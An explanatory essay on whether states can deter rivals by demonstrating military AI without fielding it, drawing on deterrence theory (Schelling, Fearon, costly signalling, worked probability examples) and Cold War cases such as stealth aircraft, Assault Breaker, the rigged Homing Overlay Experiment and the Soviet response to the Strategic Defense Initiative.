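# Deterrence by demonstrating military AI without deploying it

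## What deterrence requires, and what a demonstration can supply

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by making it expect either failure or unacceptable harm. States usually pursue it with forces already in service, such as missiles in silos or troops near a border. A state can also try to deter with a capability it has demonstrated but not deployed. It might have an AI system fly a fighter aircraft, let foreign observers see the result, and buy no such aircraft for its air force. A company can do much the same by publishing what a new AI model can do while withholding the model from most customers. Nobody has documented a case in which a display of AI deterred a rival on its own, so expectations about whether this is possible rest largely on general deterrence theory and the record of older weapons.

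A demonstration is a deliberate, observable display that a capability works, such as a test, trial, parade or published result. Deployment gives the capability to forces or other users who can employ it, and use means employing it against someone. A government may have ordinary reasons to stop at a demonstration. A prototype and a test range cost far less than a fleet with crews, spare parts and bases. A system that performs well with its engineers standing by can still fail in the field or kill the wrong people. A treaty or statute may also forbid fielding a weapon but not testing it.

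A government may also fear that deployment would set off a race. Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, studies contests for technologies such as advanced AI that could give one state a sudden, large advantage, and distinguishes them from building more of an existing weapon. Some governments stop at latency, the capacity to build a weapon quickly, without finishing one. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, called that capacity "the best deterrence", as quoted in the defence journal War on the Rocks. Showing a capability also carries a risk, since, as *Conceal or Reveal?* points out, a rival who has seen it can start to counter it.

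### Deterring and compelling

Most of the theory goes back to the American economist Thomas Schelling. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020) traces the sustained modern study of coercion, meaning influence through threats rather than force alone, to his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*.

Deterrence can work by denial or by punishment. Denial lowers the rival's chance of getting what it wants, as when an air defence that shoots down nearly everything makes an air raid pointless. Punishment leaves that chance unchanged but threatens the rival with harm if it attacks, such as the bombing of its cities. A display of AI could serve either purpose, since a swarm of interceptor drones suggests denial and a model that can break into a power grid suggests punishment.

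Coercion also includes threats meant to make a rival do something, or stop something it is already doing. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book, Schelling called this compellence and used cars to distinguish it from deterrence. A driver who parks across the road has made a deterrent threat and can then sit still, because the next driver to come along decides whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car to move has to approach so fast that only the other driver can prevent the crash. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but compellence needs a deadline, and usually an action already under way that the threatener can call off once the other side complies.

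Schelling also noted that a threat meant to make a rival stop something it is already doing has some of the character of compellence, because the rival must visibly change course. A display of military AI meant to discourage an invasion is therefore a deterrent, but using the same display to make a rival halt its own AI programme is harder. Schelling thought such demands require momentum, and a capability that stays in the laboratory has none.

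### Capability, resolve and assurance

Military planners traditionally study an enemy's capabilities rather than his intentions. Schelling thought this was the wrong approach to deterrence, which depends on intentions and on making the other side believe in them. He illustrated this with Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist walks past the London police with explosive in his pocket and his hand on the detonator. The chemist explains that the police leave him alone because they believe he would set it off, and that the explosive alone would not protect him. A successful weapons test is evidence of the ability to carry out a threat, but much weaker evidence of resolve, the willingness to do so.

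Carter, in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, an essay by a US Air Force officer on Chinese deterrence, makes the same distinction between capability and will for practitioners. Parades, press coverage and demonstrations for foreign attachés can establish that a capability exists. Showing will takes more, such as patrols close to the target's border or a limited strike. Carter also describes how, in May 1962, China feared an invasion by Taiwan and the United States and moved troops to the Taiwan Strait without announcing it, relying on the other side's intelligence services to notice. A private threat lets a rival back down without the humiliation of complying with a public one, an advantage that a televised test may give up.

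The third element is assurance, the promise that a rival who complies will not suffer anyway. "One more step and I shoot" deters only a person who believes that standing still is safe. Schelling observed that an enemy who expects an attack whatever he does has more reason to strike, and to strike sooner. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, adds that the victim has to know which behaviour will bring the violence and which will prevent it. An impressive display can therefore weaken assurance while strengthening the threat.

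### Why announcements carry little weight

If displays are expensive and give secrets away, a state might prefer to just tell its rival how strong it is. The standard explanation of why this fails comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which begins with the puzzle of why rational governments go to war at all. War destroys things both sides value, so two such governments should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting.

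His example has two players dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. If both players are certain they would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much. A convincing display of strength could in principle make a deal possible again by bringing their estimates of who would win back into line.

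A state can rarely convince an adversary of its strength with words alone, because a weak state gains by claiming to be strong and its adversary knows that. Fearon cites the crisis of July 1914. The German secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and three days later Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. In 1904 it was Russia that underestimated its opponent. Russian leaders felt almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff, who knew much more about both armies, gave Japan a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply announced its strength, and explaining how it planned to win might have given away its advantage.

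A costly signal gets around some of this because a bluffer would lose too much by imitating it. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts such signals in AI policy into four kinds. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the two oldest. A state "burns money" when it pays up front whatever happens next, for instance by mobilising troops. It "burns bridges" when it publicly stakes its reputation, so that it suffers a loss only if a rival challenges it and it backs down.

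A demonstration followed by restraint is mostly burnt money, because the owner has paid for the test but is not obliged to field the weapon or fire it later. In Sawada and colleagues' model, this is usually the weaker position. A state does better to burn bridges if it can make its own retreat costly enough. But that cost can also lock a half-hearted defender into a war, and if the cost is too small, it encourages bluffing, which challengers then test.

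Sawada and colleagues propose that a state decide, by law or through an automated system, which observable actions will follow from which level of resolve before it knows how much it will care about a particular dispute. The signal can then require little spending, because the rule gives it its meaning. In some versions the meaning is reversed, and spending nothing signals resolve. All this is theory, and they acknowledge that evidence is thin for public commitments strong enough to bind a government.

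Signals of capability have one advantage over signals of resolve, in that a state without a working weapon cannot stage a genuine test, though it may be able to fake one. In *Signals of strength*, Montgomery (2019) argues that scholars have neglected such displays because they mostly assumed that states hide their strength, show it off for prestige, or use demonstrations to communicate interests and resolve. Montgomery contends that successful deterrence can depend on a display because outsiders find military strength hard to judge.

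### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the requirements fit together. A challenger is considering an attack. It puts its chance of success at p, values the prize at V = 100 and expects the attack to cost c = 40. If it cares only about the average outcome, and staying at peace is worth 0, it attacks when

p × V − c > 0

With p = 0.6, the attack is worth 60 − 40 = 20, so the challenger would attack. Suppose the defender then demonstrates a new defensive system. If this convinces the challenger that its chance of success is 0.35, the attack is worth 35 − 40 = −5, and the challenger does not attack. This is deterrence by denial, because the demonstration lowers the challenger's estimate of p. To deter the same attack by punishment, with p still at 0.6, the defender would have to raise the expected cost c above 60.

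Suppose the challenger believes the display with probability q, which lowers its estimate of success to 0.35, and otherwise keeps its old estimate of 0.6. Its overall estimate is then 0.35q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 − 0.25q. Attacking stops being worthwhile only when this estimate falls below 0.4, which requires q above 0.8.

Assurance affects the value of holding back. If the challenger thinks it will suffer a loss of 50 with probability r even if it complies, holding back is worth −50r instead of 0. Attacking is still worth −5 if the challenger fully believes the display, so it holds back only if 50r is less than 5, meaning r is below 0.1.

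| Challenger's beliefs | Value of attacking | Value of holding back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display, p = 0.6 | 20 | 0 | Attacks |
| Display fully believed | −5 | 0 | Holds back |
| Display believed with q = 0.5 | 7.5 | 0 | Attacks |
| Display fully believed, r = 0.2 | −5 | −10 | Attacks |

Capability, belief and assurance are separate requirements, and a failure in any of them is enough to bring on the attack. Weaker assurance also raises the level of belief needed. Deterrence holds only if q > 0.8 + 2r, where q is the challenger's confidence in the display and r is the risk it sees of suffering even if it does not attack. If that risk is 5%, the challenger must be more than 90% confident in the display to be deterred.

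A high q is hard to achieve for a capability that nobody has deployed, because the challenger has to believe that the test was genuine, that the defender could field the system in time, and that the defender would then choose to use it. If the challenger gives these probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, and they are independent, q is about 0.77, and the challenger attacks even though it finds each step likely. Deployment would remove most of the doubt about whether the system would be ready in time.

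### Ladders and lost control

In the example, the attack is a single decision. Cold War strategists worried more about a sequence of moves, and the best-known attempt to map one is the escalation ladder of the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. The ladder is a series of increasingly severe steps, or rungs, each of which gives both sides a chance to stop. In 1960 Kahn still wrote that escalation was probably uncontrollable. According to the magazine Prospect, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 suggested that governments could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step, and the ladder followed in 1965.

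Kahn's escalation ladder has 44 rungs in seven groups, from a crisis that is partly pretence up to "spasm" war. In Kahn's text, which Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* reproduces, displays appear on several rungs. Rung 5 is a show of force, where one side hints by its actions that violence is thinkable. At rung 18, one side uses major weapons in a way that does no obvious damage but looks menacing or reckless. Rung 26 is a "harmless" attack on the enemy's territory, perhaps on an empty desert. A laboratory trial or a published test result would sit near the bottom, if it counts as a rung at all.

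*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) gives a different account of how small steps frighten people. It starts from the rule that a threatener should promise to act, because saying that one may act admits that one may not, and invites the opponent to guess. The exception is what Schelling called the threat that leaves something to chance, where the final outcome is partly outside the threatener's control. A driver with an armed hitchhiker aboard can press the accelerator to the floor and refuse to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver does not need to want a crash, since the speed creates the risk. Schelling saw limited war in Europe the same way, as a series of trip wires, each with some chance of setting off a general war.

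A state that demonstrates a capability and hints that it might use it keeps full control over the decision, and Schelling thought this kind of threat was weak. To strengthen the threat by leaving something to chance, the state would have to give up some control, for example by putting the system on alert or letting it act without human approval. That would go well beyond demonstration.

Real crises also don't escalate in a fixed order. Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) notes that Kahn offered the ladder as an aid to understanding and warned against treating it as a template. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) criticizes the Cold War literature for relying on rational choice, which might be scarce once someone had used a nuclear weapon. The Strategy Bridge's *Reconstructing the Ladder* attributes the problem to the opponent's freedom to choose and to chance, which can make escalation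 unexpectedly easy at some points and hard at others. Crises also spread to other places. In 1962, American officials feared that an attack on Cuba would lead the Soviet Union to seize West Berlin. A government that intends a test as a low rung on the ladder therefore cannot be sure that its rival will see it that way.

### The security dilemma

A rival may read a display as a threat even when the owner means only to protect itself. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer can leave another less safe. Fearon doubted that the dilemma explains war by itself, since two nervous states could still strike a bargain. He saw the danger in a commitment problem, where a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to demand more later. Its rival may therefore prefer a preventive attack, meant to stop the state from gaining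 a new capability.

His model makes the condition exact. Let w₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war now and w₂ its higher chance in the next period and ever after. Let k be the declining state's cost of war, and δ, between 0 and 1, the weight that both sides give to the next period relative to the present one. The declining state attacks at once when

δw₂ − w₁ > k(1 − δ)²

A state attacks when the decline it expects in its position is large compared with the damage it would suffer in a war. The poor terms it would have to accept in peacetime are reason enough to attack, even if it does not fear a later invasion.

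A demonstration without deployment fits this condition closely. It raises the rival's estimate of w₂, the future balance, but leaves w₁, the present balance, unchanged because the weapon is not yet in service. Deployment would raise w₁ as well and narrow the gap. On this reasoning, the period between a successful test and a fielded force is the most dangerous one, and demonstrating a weapon while delaying its deployment prolongs it. Fearon saw one way to avoid this danger, which is for the rising state to limit the sources of its new strength so that its rival has less to fear.

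*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) raises the same worry about AI. It argues that adversaries who believe the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI could take extreme preventive action, whether or not such an advantage is technically possible. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a smaller version of the problem, in which a government that publicly names its AI facilities as strategic assets to warn attackers off also tells them what is valuable and perhaps vulnerable.

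### How much of this applies to AI

Little research directly addresses AI demonstrations. Montgomery found few studies of capability displays of any kind, and the work on AI and deterrence consists mostly of argument. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, gives reasons to expect AI to complicate deterrence. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a weapon, and its effect depends on what a military builds it into. Even its engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and companies keep their models and data private, so outsiders have little they can use to check a display. Autonomy and speed could make a threat more believable, but they undercut assurance if nobody can call the system back in time. Lonergan presents these as propositions that still need to be tested.

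Older military displays offer partial analogies. Stealth aircraft, nuclear programmes that stopped early and anti-satellite missiles all left physical traces that a rival could photograph, track or count, but an AI model leaves far fewer. Those cases can show how governments react once they believe a display. Evidence on whether they would believe a display of software has to come from the much shorter record of AI-flown fighters, drone swarms and restricted models.

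## American displays of unfielded weapons, 1975 to 1991

In the 1970s NATO planners worried about the large conventional forces of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance in Europe. American defence officials looked for an advantage in sensors and electronics instead of trying to match those forces in size, an approach later called the offset strategy. The Soviet Union learned of some of the resulting weapons years before any American unit had them, and others never entered service.

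The three programmes that bear most directly on deterrence by demonstration are stealth aircraft, an anti-tank system called Assault Breaker, and a series of missile-defence tests called the Homing Overlay Experiment. These cases are unusually informative because historians now know partly how Soviet officials reacted. The effect of the displays is still hard to isolate, because the United States had thousands of deployed nuclear weapons throughout and nobody can say what the Soviet Union would have done without the displays.

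### Stealth aircraft

A stealth aircraft is hard for radar to detect, mainly because its shape and materials send little of the radar's signal back to the receiver. American interest in stealth grew after the Vietnam War and the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, in which ground-based defences destroyed many attacking aircraft. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020), a study of when governments should reveal or hide their weapons, describes the programme that followed. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid Lockheed and Northrop to build full-scale models for radar testing, and in April 1976 Lockheed got permission to build two test aircraft under the code name Have Blue. From 1977 these flew against various radars, including real Soviet equipment, and proved almost undetectable.

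The flights showed the Americans that stealth worked, but the government kept the results secret. The existence of the research was already public. The trade magazine Aviation Week had reported in June 1975 that the Pentagon was paying for a combat aircraft that could evade radar, and later articles covered the competition between the companies, Lockheed's contract and the first flights. The Soviet Union therefore knew about stealth within a year of the first studies, but knew little about how well it worked.

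On 22 August 1980, Defence Secretary Harold Brown officially confirmed that the United States was developing stealth, a technology that he said "alters the military balance significantly". He did not confirm that an aircraft was on its way into service, but his announcement still shocked the programme's managers. Mahnken attributes the timing largely to factors other than deterrence. It was an election year, and news of something better helped the Carter administration answer critics of its decision to cancel the B-1 bomber. The F-117, the attack aircraft that grew out of Have Blue, was also about two years from deployment and would soon need budgets too large to hide.

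For the next three years, no unit could use the capability that the United States had announced. The Air Force declared the F-117 operational in October 1983 and hid it at a new $200 million base in the Nevada desert for another five years. In 1986 Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger kept it out of an air strike on Libya to avoid revealing that it existed. The Pentagon unveiled it on 10 November 1988, two days after the presidential election. Stealth was therefore a case of demonstration without deployment only until 1983.

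American intelligence agencies believed that the Soviet Union understood the threat from stealth aircraft but could do little about it soon. In 1985 they estimated that Soviet air defences would stay vulnerable to stealth for at least ten years, because the sensors were inadequate, the network was enormous and expensive to replace, and new equipment took about a decade to develop. The agencies had unusually good information about these defences, including from Adolf Tolkachev, a senior engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau who spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985.

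Mahnken reports that after the F-117's deployment the Soviet military raised its air-defence budget by 8% a year, enough to double it in nine years. It bought new radars, anti-aircraft missiles and interceptors. It is uncertain how much of this spending was a response to stealth. The Soviet Union had spent more on air defence than on nuclear weapons until the early 1960s, and still spent about 15% of its military budget on air defence after that. The Reagan administration had also revived the B-1, a bomber meant to fly in under Soviet radar, and defending against it required some of the same new equipment.

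Even if stealth caused the increase, causing it is different from deterring the Soviet Union. American strategists hoped that Moscow would divert money from offensive weapons to defensive ones, and Weinberger claimed in 1987 that the threat of American bombers had already made it invest the equivalent of more than $120 billion in air defence. A rival that spends this way has taken the threat seriously but is still competing. Mahnken gives no example of a Soviet military move that stealth prevented.

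### When a secret can be shown

Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, said that "there's no deterrence in a black program", meaning a secret one. Northrop's Tacit Blue, an extreme example, flew 135 missions between 1982 and 1985 and showed that a stealthy aircraft could watch a battlefield from close to the front without enemy radar detecting it. The Pentagon never put it into production and did not acknowledge it until 1996, so the flights could not have influenced a rival that did not know about them.

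But some weapons stop working once the enemy knows about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls these clandestine capabilities. A new tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but a technique for disabling missiles through a flaw in their electronics may not, because the enemy can repair the flaw. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret because it feared the Soviet Union would make them quieter. A spy ring eventually gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover even part of its advantage.

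Green and Long propose two variables for deciding whether to reveal such a capability. One is its uniqueness, meaning whether the state could do the same job another way if it lost the capability. The other is the rival's ability to counter it. Their longer article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, concludes that states are more likely to signal a capability when they can duplicate it and doubt that the rival can counter it.

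Canopy Wing, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s, was a clear case for secrecy. According to East German intelligence sources, it was supposed to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. The United States had no substitute for it, and the Soviet Union could fairly easily have fixed the weakness it exploited. After Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, however, the Reagan administration exposed an intelligence capability by publishing intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air-defence forces would have found new procedures and encryption expensive and were likely to resist a major overhaul anyway.

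Stealth falls between these two. It was hard to replace, which was a reason for secrecy, but the Soviet Union could not counter it quickly, which made disclosure less dangerous. The United States also seems to have eased the dilemma by revealing what stealth could do while lying about how it worked. French intelligence had obtained a list of the Western technology Soviet spies wanted, and American officials allegedly used it to feed them false information. In 1988 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union knew enough about stealth to anticipate the threat and perhaps to guide its own research, but saw no evidence of a working countermeasure. Green and Long say only that this partial disclosure may have strengthened deterrence.

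Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends the same method more generally, which is to convince the audience that the force can do the job while withholding the technical data. Holmes, who teaches at the US Naval War College, adds that extreme secrecy makes a force less effective, because people who never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions will use it badly. According to Mahnken, France developed the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun, so secretly in the 1860s that its soldiers had little chance to work out how to use it, and it made little difference in the Franco-Prussian War.

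A rival who sees a display can also copy the technology. David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised this problem of diffusion, the spread of a technology to other states, in reply to Green and Long. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debate it in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*. Diffusion matters because a rival can use a copy against the owner, whereas a countermeasure only cancels the owner's advantage. Even a display that reveals no technical details shows other governments that the technology is possible.

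Some Soviet evidence supports the worry that demonstrating a weapon prompts rivals to copy it. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig's study of internal Soviet documents, found that Moscow approved a fighter-launched anti-satellite missile two weeks after the second American test of a similar weapon in 1984. The project never reached flight tests. Stealth spread more slowly. In 1984 the CIA thought that any Soviet stealth programme was at a very early stage and would probably not produce an aircraft before the 1990s. Evidently a rival needs more than the knowledge that a weapon is possible, and how much more depends on how hard the weapon is to build.

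### Assault Breaker

Assault Breaker was closer to a pure demonstration than stealth was, because the United States never fielded it as a complete system. War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy* describes it as a concept demonstration designed to "rip the heart" out of a Soviet conventional attack on NATO. Soviet forces planned to attack in waves, with fresh divisions moving up from the rear to exploit any gap the first ones made. NATO could perhaps hold the first wave, but it had few non-nuclear ways to stop the later ones.

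DARPA's answer was to link several technologies. An aircraft would use radar to pick out columns of moving vehicles far behind the front. A ground station would process the data, launch a missile towards the column and correct the missile's course in flight. Over the target, the missile would release small munitions, each of which would find and attack a tank by itself. In trials at the White Sands range in New Mexico in 1982, the munitions from one missile hit five stationary tanks. The trials did not show whether the whole system would work against moving columns in bad weather with the enemy jamming the radar. Parts of the idea went into later American weapons, including a radar aircraft and a long-range army missile that were both used in the Gulf War of 1991.

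The purpose was deterrence by denial, since the Soviet Union would have little reason to invade if its reserves could not reach the front. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, had promoted a strategy in which the Soviet Union might fight and win a large conventional war in Europe with a reasonable chance of avoiding a global nuclear exchange. An accurate conventional weapon that could destroy Soviet reserves threatened that strategy without requiring NATO to use nuclear weapons first.

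Ogarkov and the officers around him took the American work very seriously. They wrote about "reconnaissance-strike complexes", networks that connect sensors directly to long-range weapons, and saw them as part of a revolution in warfare. In May 1984, when the United States had some successful trials but no fielded system, Ogarkov told the Soviet military newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda that these complexes could make conventional weapons at least ten times more destructive, with effects close to those of weapons of mass destruction.

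One reason for this readiness to believe may be that the trials fitted what Soviet theorists already expected. Mahnken suggests that a revelation has more effect on a rival that deeply believes in American technological superiority. Ogarkov also had a reason to emphasize the threat, since he wanted the Soviet Union to invest in the same technologies. His statements are evidence that senior officers considered precision weapons important, but they don't establish that Assault Breaker in particular changed Soviet plans, because the same officers were also watching cruise missiles, new aircraft and advances in computing.

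The case is at most suggestive evidence of deterrence. A display of an incomplete system impressed an expert audience, and the Soviet Union did not invade Western Europe. But it had not invaded in the previous three decades either, and NATO's nuclear weapons gave it a strong reason not to. Ogarkov responded by calling for Soviet weapons of the same kind, which would have increased competition.

### The Homing Overlay Experiment

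Soviet officers may have read more into Assault Breaker than the trials had proved. The US Army planned to create such an impression deliberately with the Homing Overlay Experiment. The experiment tested whether an interceptor could destroy a missile's warhead by flying into it, whereas earlier defences had relied on a nuclear explosion nearby. The Army fired a target missile from California and an interceptor from the Pacific, and the interceptor was supposed to find the target with an infrared sensor and steer into its path.

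Four tests took place between February 1983 and June 1984. The first three failed, but in the fourth the interceptor hit its target. The result had great political importance because in March 1983 President Reagan had announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", which aimed to protect the United States from Soviet missiles. The hit looked like the first proof that such a defence was achievable.

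In August 1993 The New York Times reported that the successful fourth test had been a fraud. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*, project scientists told The New York Times that they had rigged it, partly so that Congress would keep funding the project. Former Reagan officials said that Weinberger had approved a deception programme, which he would neither confirm nor deny. One military officer said the programme "wasn't designed to deceive Congress" and that others had used it improperly.

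*Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), a report by GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, confirms that a deception plan had existed. The Army intended to make near misses look like hits by blowing up the target when the interceptor came close, to mislead the Soviet Union and influence arms-control talks. The plan was in place for the first two tests but did not affect their results, and the Defense Department dropped it before the third. Mahnken writes that the plan lasted through the third test, but GAO's account is better evidence because its investigators worked from the test records.

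GAO also found that data from the fourth test were consistent with a collision, and that the collision, rather than an explosive charge, destroyed the target. The interceptor's own infrared sensor guided its final manoeuvres, and there was no hidden homing beacon. Some of the deception equipment was still aboard the target but did not interfere with the test.

However, the Army had made the target in the fourth test more visible in infrared. GAO thought this reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would perform. The Defense Department did not tell Congress about this change or the earlier deception plan. The test proved that the interceptor could find and hit a brightened target, but it was weaker evidence that the interceptor would find a real Soviet warhead, because Soviet designers would have every reason to make their warheads dim.

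Mahnken lists several reasons why officials gave up the deception. Two misses had already made it hard to present the system as reliable. Keeping the secret took staff away from other work and became harder as the missile-defence programme grew. Officials also feared that if the Soviet Union caught the United States bluffing about one weapon, it would doubt American technology in general. Such doubt would have made honest displays less convincing too, including those of stealth.

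Bluffing has worked better with simpler displays. At the Soviet Aviation Day parade of 1955, the air force made its small fleet of Bison bombers look much larger in a flypast, which helped to start an American scare about a "bomber gap". The United States responded by building more bombers, so the bluff left the Soviet Union facing a stronger rival.

### How much a doubtful test proves

If deterrence can depend on a display, as Montgomery argues, the display has to be credible, and the Homing Overlay Experiment shows why a rival might doubt one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives a way to calculate how much a rival should learn from a test that might be rigged.

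Suppose a Soviet analyst thinks there is a 0.2 chance that an interceptor works. A working interceptor passes its test with probability 0.8. A dud, meaning one that does not work, passes with probability d, through luck or because someone has rigged the test. After seeing a pass, the analyst's new estimate that the interceptor works should be

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × d)

The numerator is the chance that the interceptor works and passes the test, and the denominator is the chance that it passes whether or not it works. If the test is strict and a dud passes only 2% of the time, the fraction is 0.16 / 0.176, or about 0.91. If a dud passes half the time, it is 0.16 / 0.56, or about 0.29.

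| Chance that a dud passes | Belief that the interceptor works, after a pass |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.91 |
| 5% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.20 |

The analyst sees the same explosion in every row. In the last row, a dud is as likely to pass as a working interceptor, so the test provides no information and the analyst's belief stays at 0.2.

The analyst would not know whether the test was strict or rigged. Suppose the analyst sees a 10% chance that it was rigged, and that a dud passes a rigged test half the time and a strict one 2% of the time. A dud then has a 6.8% chance of passing, and a successful test raises the analyst's confidence that the weapon works to only about 75%. If deterrence needed more than 80% confidence, as in the previous section's worked example, a perceived chance of rigging of just over 6% would be enough to prevent it.

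A state with a working weapon has reason to worry about a reputation for bluffing. A bluff helps only while the rival doesn't suspect it, and once the rival becomes suspicious, the suspicion remains even when the state later has a real weapon to demonstrate. The Army's fourth test was genuine, but a Soviet analyst who knew of the deception plan would have had good reason to doubt it.

With a strict test, a single miss would lower the analyst's belief from 0.2 to about 0.05. Three misses in a row would lower it almost to zero, and it would still be low after a later success. But engineers fix faults between tests, so the fourth interceptor was partly a new device and the earlier misses should have counted for less. The analyst would have had to guess how much had changed.

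The owner could make a display more convincing by letting the rival choose the target or read the instruments, but this would reveal how the weapon works. Without such access, observers tend to judge by appearances. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's point that Soviet warships looked formidable during the Cold War because they carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck. American ships were better armed but looked weak because they stored their missiles inside the hull. Observers can see even less of a military AI system, because it is software.

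### The Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative

The Strategic Defense Initiative as a whole was a much larger display than any single test. Its supporters argue that it confronted the Soviet Union with a technological race the country could not afford, drove Soviet leaders to make concessions and so helped to end the Cold War. If they were right, a research programme that never produced the promised missile shield would be one of the most successful uses of coercion on record.

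Podvig checked this against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. The Soviet leadership condemned Reagan's announcement at once. It saw missile defence as an attempt to weaken Soviet retaliation after an American first strike, and was little reassured by the programme's defensive purpose. But the announcement had little immediate effect on weapons policy. The commission that oversaw the Soviet military industry held about 20 meetings in the third quarter of 1983, and Podvig could not link the subject of any of them to the American plan. A group of experts under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of lasers and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

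Soviet weapons designers were more enthusiastic, because the American programme helped them ask for money. In July 1985 the government approved two large collections of projects, one for missile defences on the ground and one for weapons and other systems in space. It wanted the necessary technology by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed a defence of its own, but made no commitment to deploy one. Most of the projects were older than the American initiative, and some had started in the 1970s.

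Skif was a Soviet plan for a laser weapon in orbit. In 1985 the government ordered an early launch of a mock-up with little working equipment. The industry wanted to show that it could build complex systems in space. By early 1987, however, the Soviet leadership was more interested in an arms-control agreement and decided that a display would do more harm than good, so officials removed every experiment that might look like a weapons test. The mock-up flew in May 1987 but failed to reach orbit because of a software error. Podvig thinks the failure probably saved Moscow from a diplomatic setback.

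The Soviet Union found a cheaper answer than copying the American programme. In October 1986, two days after a summit in Reykjavik at which Reagan had refused to limit missile defence, the leadership asked for ways to defeat it. The resulting plans included missiles with shorter engine burns, which would leave the defence less time to hit them during launch, and missiles that rotated so that a laser could not heat one spot. Designers also studied missiles that would split into as many as ten parts early in flight, giving the defence many more targets. Other projects aimed to destroy the defence's satellites. Most of this work used proven technology.

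Soviet leaders carried out almost none of the missile countermeasures, because they had intended them for use only if arms control failed or the United States abandoned the treaty limiting missile defences. But having the plans gave them enough confidence to go ahead with arms reductions. In 1987 they effectively dropped their objections to the American programme and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles.

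Podvig concludes that the response is unlikely to have put measurable stress on the Soviet economy. Military spending was a heavy burden, but the most expensive projects already existed, and most of the others never got beyond research on paper. The American programme also failed to dissuade the Soviet Union from investing in ballistic missiles, and instead prompted work on missiles that could get through a defence. One of these projects, a gliding warhead, flew twice in 1990 and again in 2004, when Russia presented it as an answer to newer American missile defences. Podvig regards the programme as an obstacle that the two sides had to get around in the arms-control talks.

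Mahnken, however, quotes Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, who recalled that Soviet leaders treated Reagan's statement "as a real threat" and were convinced that American technology "had scored again". Memoirs by other officials also describe serious concern, including about how far the Soviet Union lagged in computers. The two accounts can be reconciled, because Dobrynin describes what leaders feared, while Podvig's documents record what the government decided to build. Soviet leaders could be impressed by American technology and still conclude, once their engineers had studied it, that they could defeat it at an acceptable price.

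Kataev's papers come from one part of the Soviet system and cannot show everything its leaders thought. They are still much better evidence about programmes and budgets than later recollections, and they are strong evidence against the claim that missile defence bankrupted the Soviet Union.

### Choosing what to reveal, and when

Mahnken's classification helps explain why people disagree about whether such displays worked. Most weapons programmes are public from the start, like the B-1 bomber, and some are secret until the government decides to reveal them, like the F-117. In what Mahnken calls selective disclosure, a government uses publicity to provoke a reaction. This includes demonstrations that signal a new capability and the intention to use it, "dead ends" that lure a rival into unproductive work, and "divestitures" that get some last value from a weapon that is becoming less useful.

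The clearest example of a dead end is from before the 1970s. The United States worked on several very fast, high-flying aircraft, including the XB-70 bomber, but never deployed most of them. The Soviet Union responded with the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile, which were very expensive and not well suited to stopping the low-flying bombers the United States actually used. This was a good result for American strategists, but a display meant to waste a rival's money works only if the rival keeps competing. Deterrence is different because its purpose is to persuade the rival that some course of action is no longer worthwhile.

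Mahnken suggests five things to consider before revealing a capability: how much the rival cares about it, how the rival's bureaucracy will react, how quickly the rival can counter it, how much countering it will cost, and how soon the revealing state can take the next step. Stealth was slow and expensive to counter, since the Soviet Union had to rethink a huge radar network. Missile defence was less expensive to counter, because Soviet engineers could plan countermeasures using mostly familiar technology. The Soviet Union cared a great deal about both, which shows that getting a rival's attention is not enough to make a display succeed.

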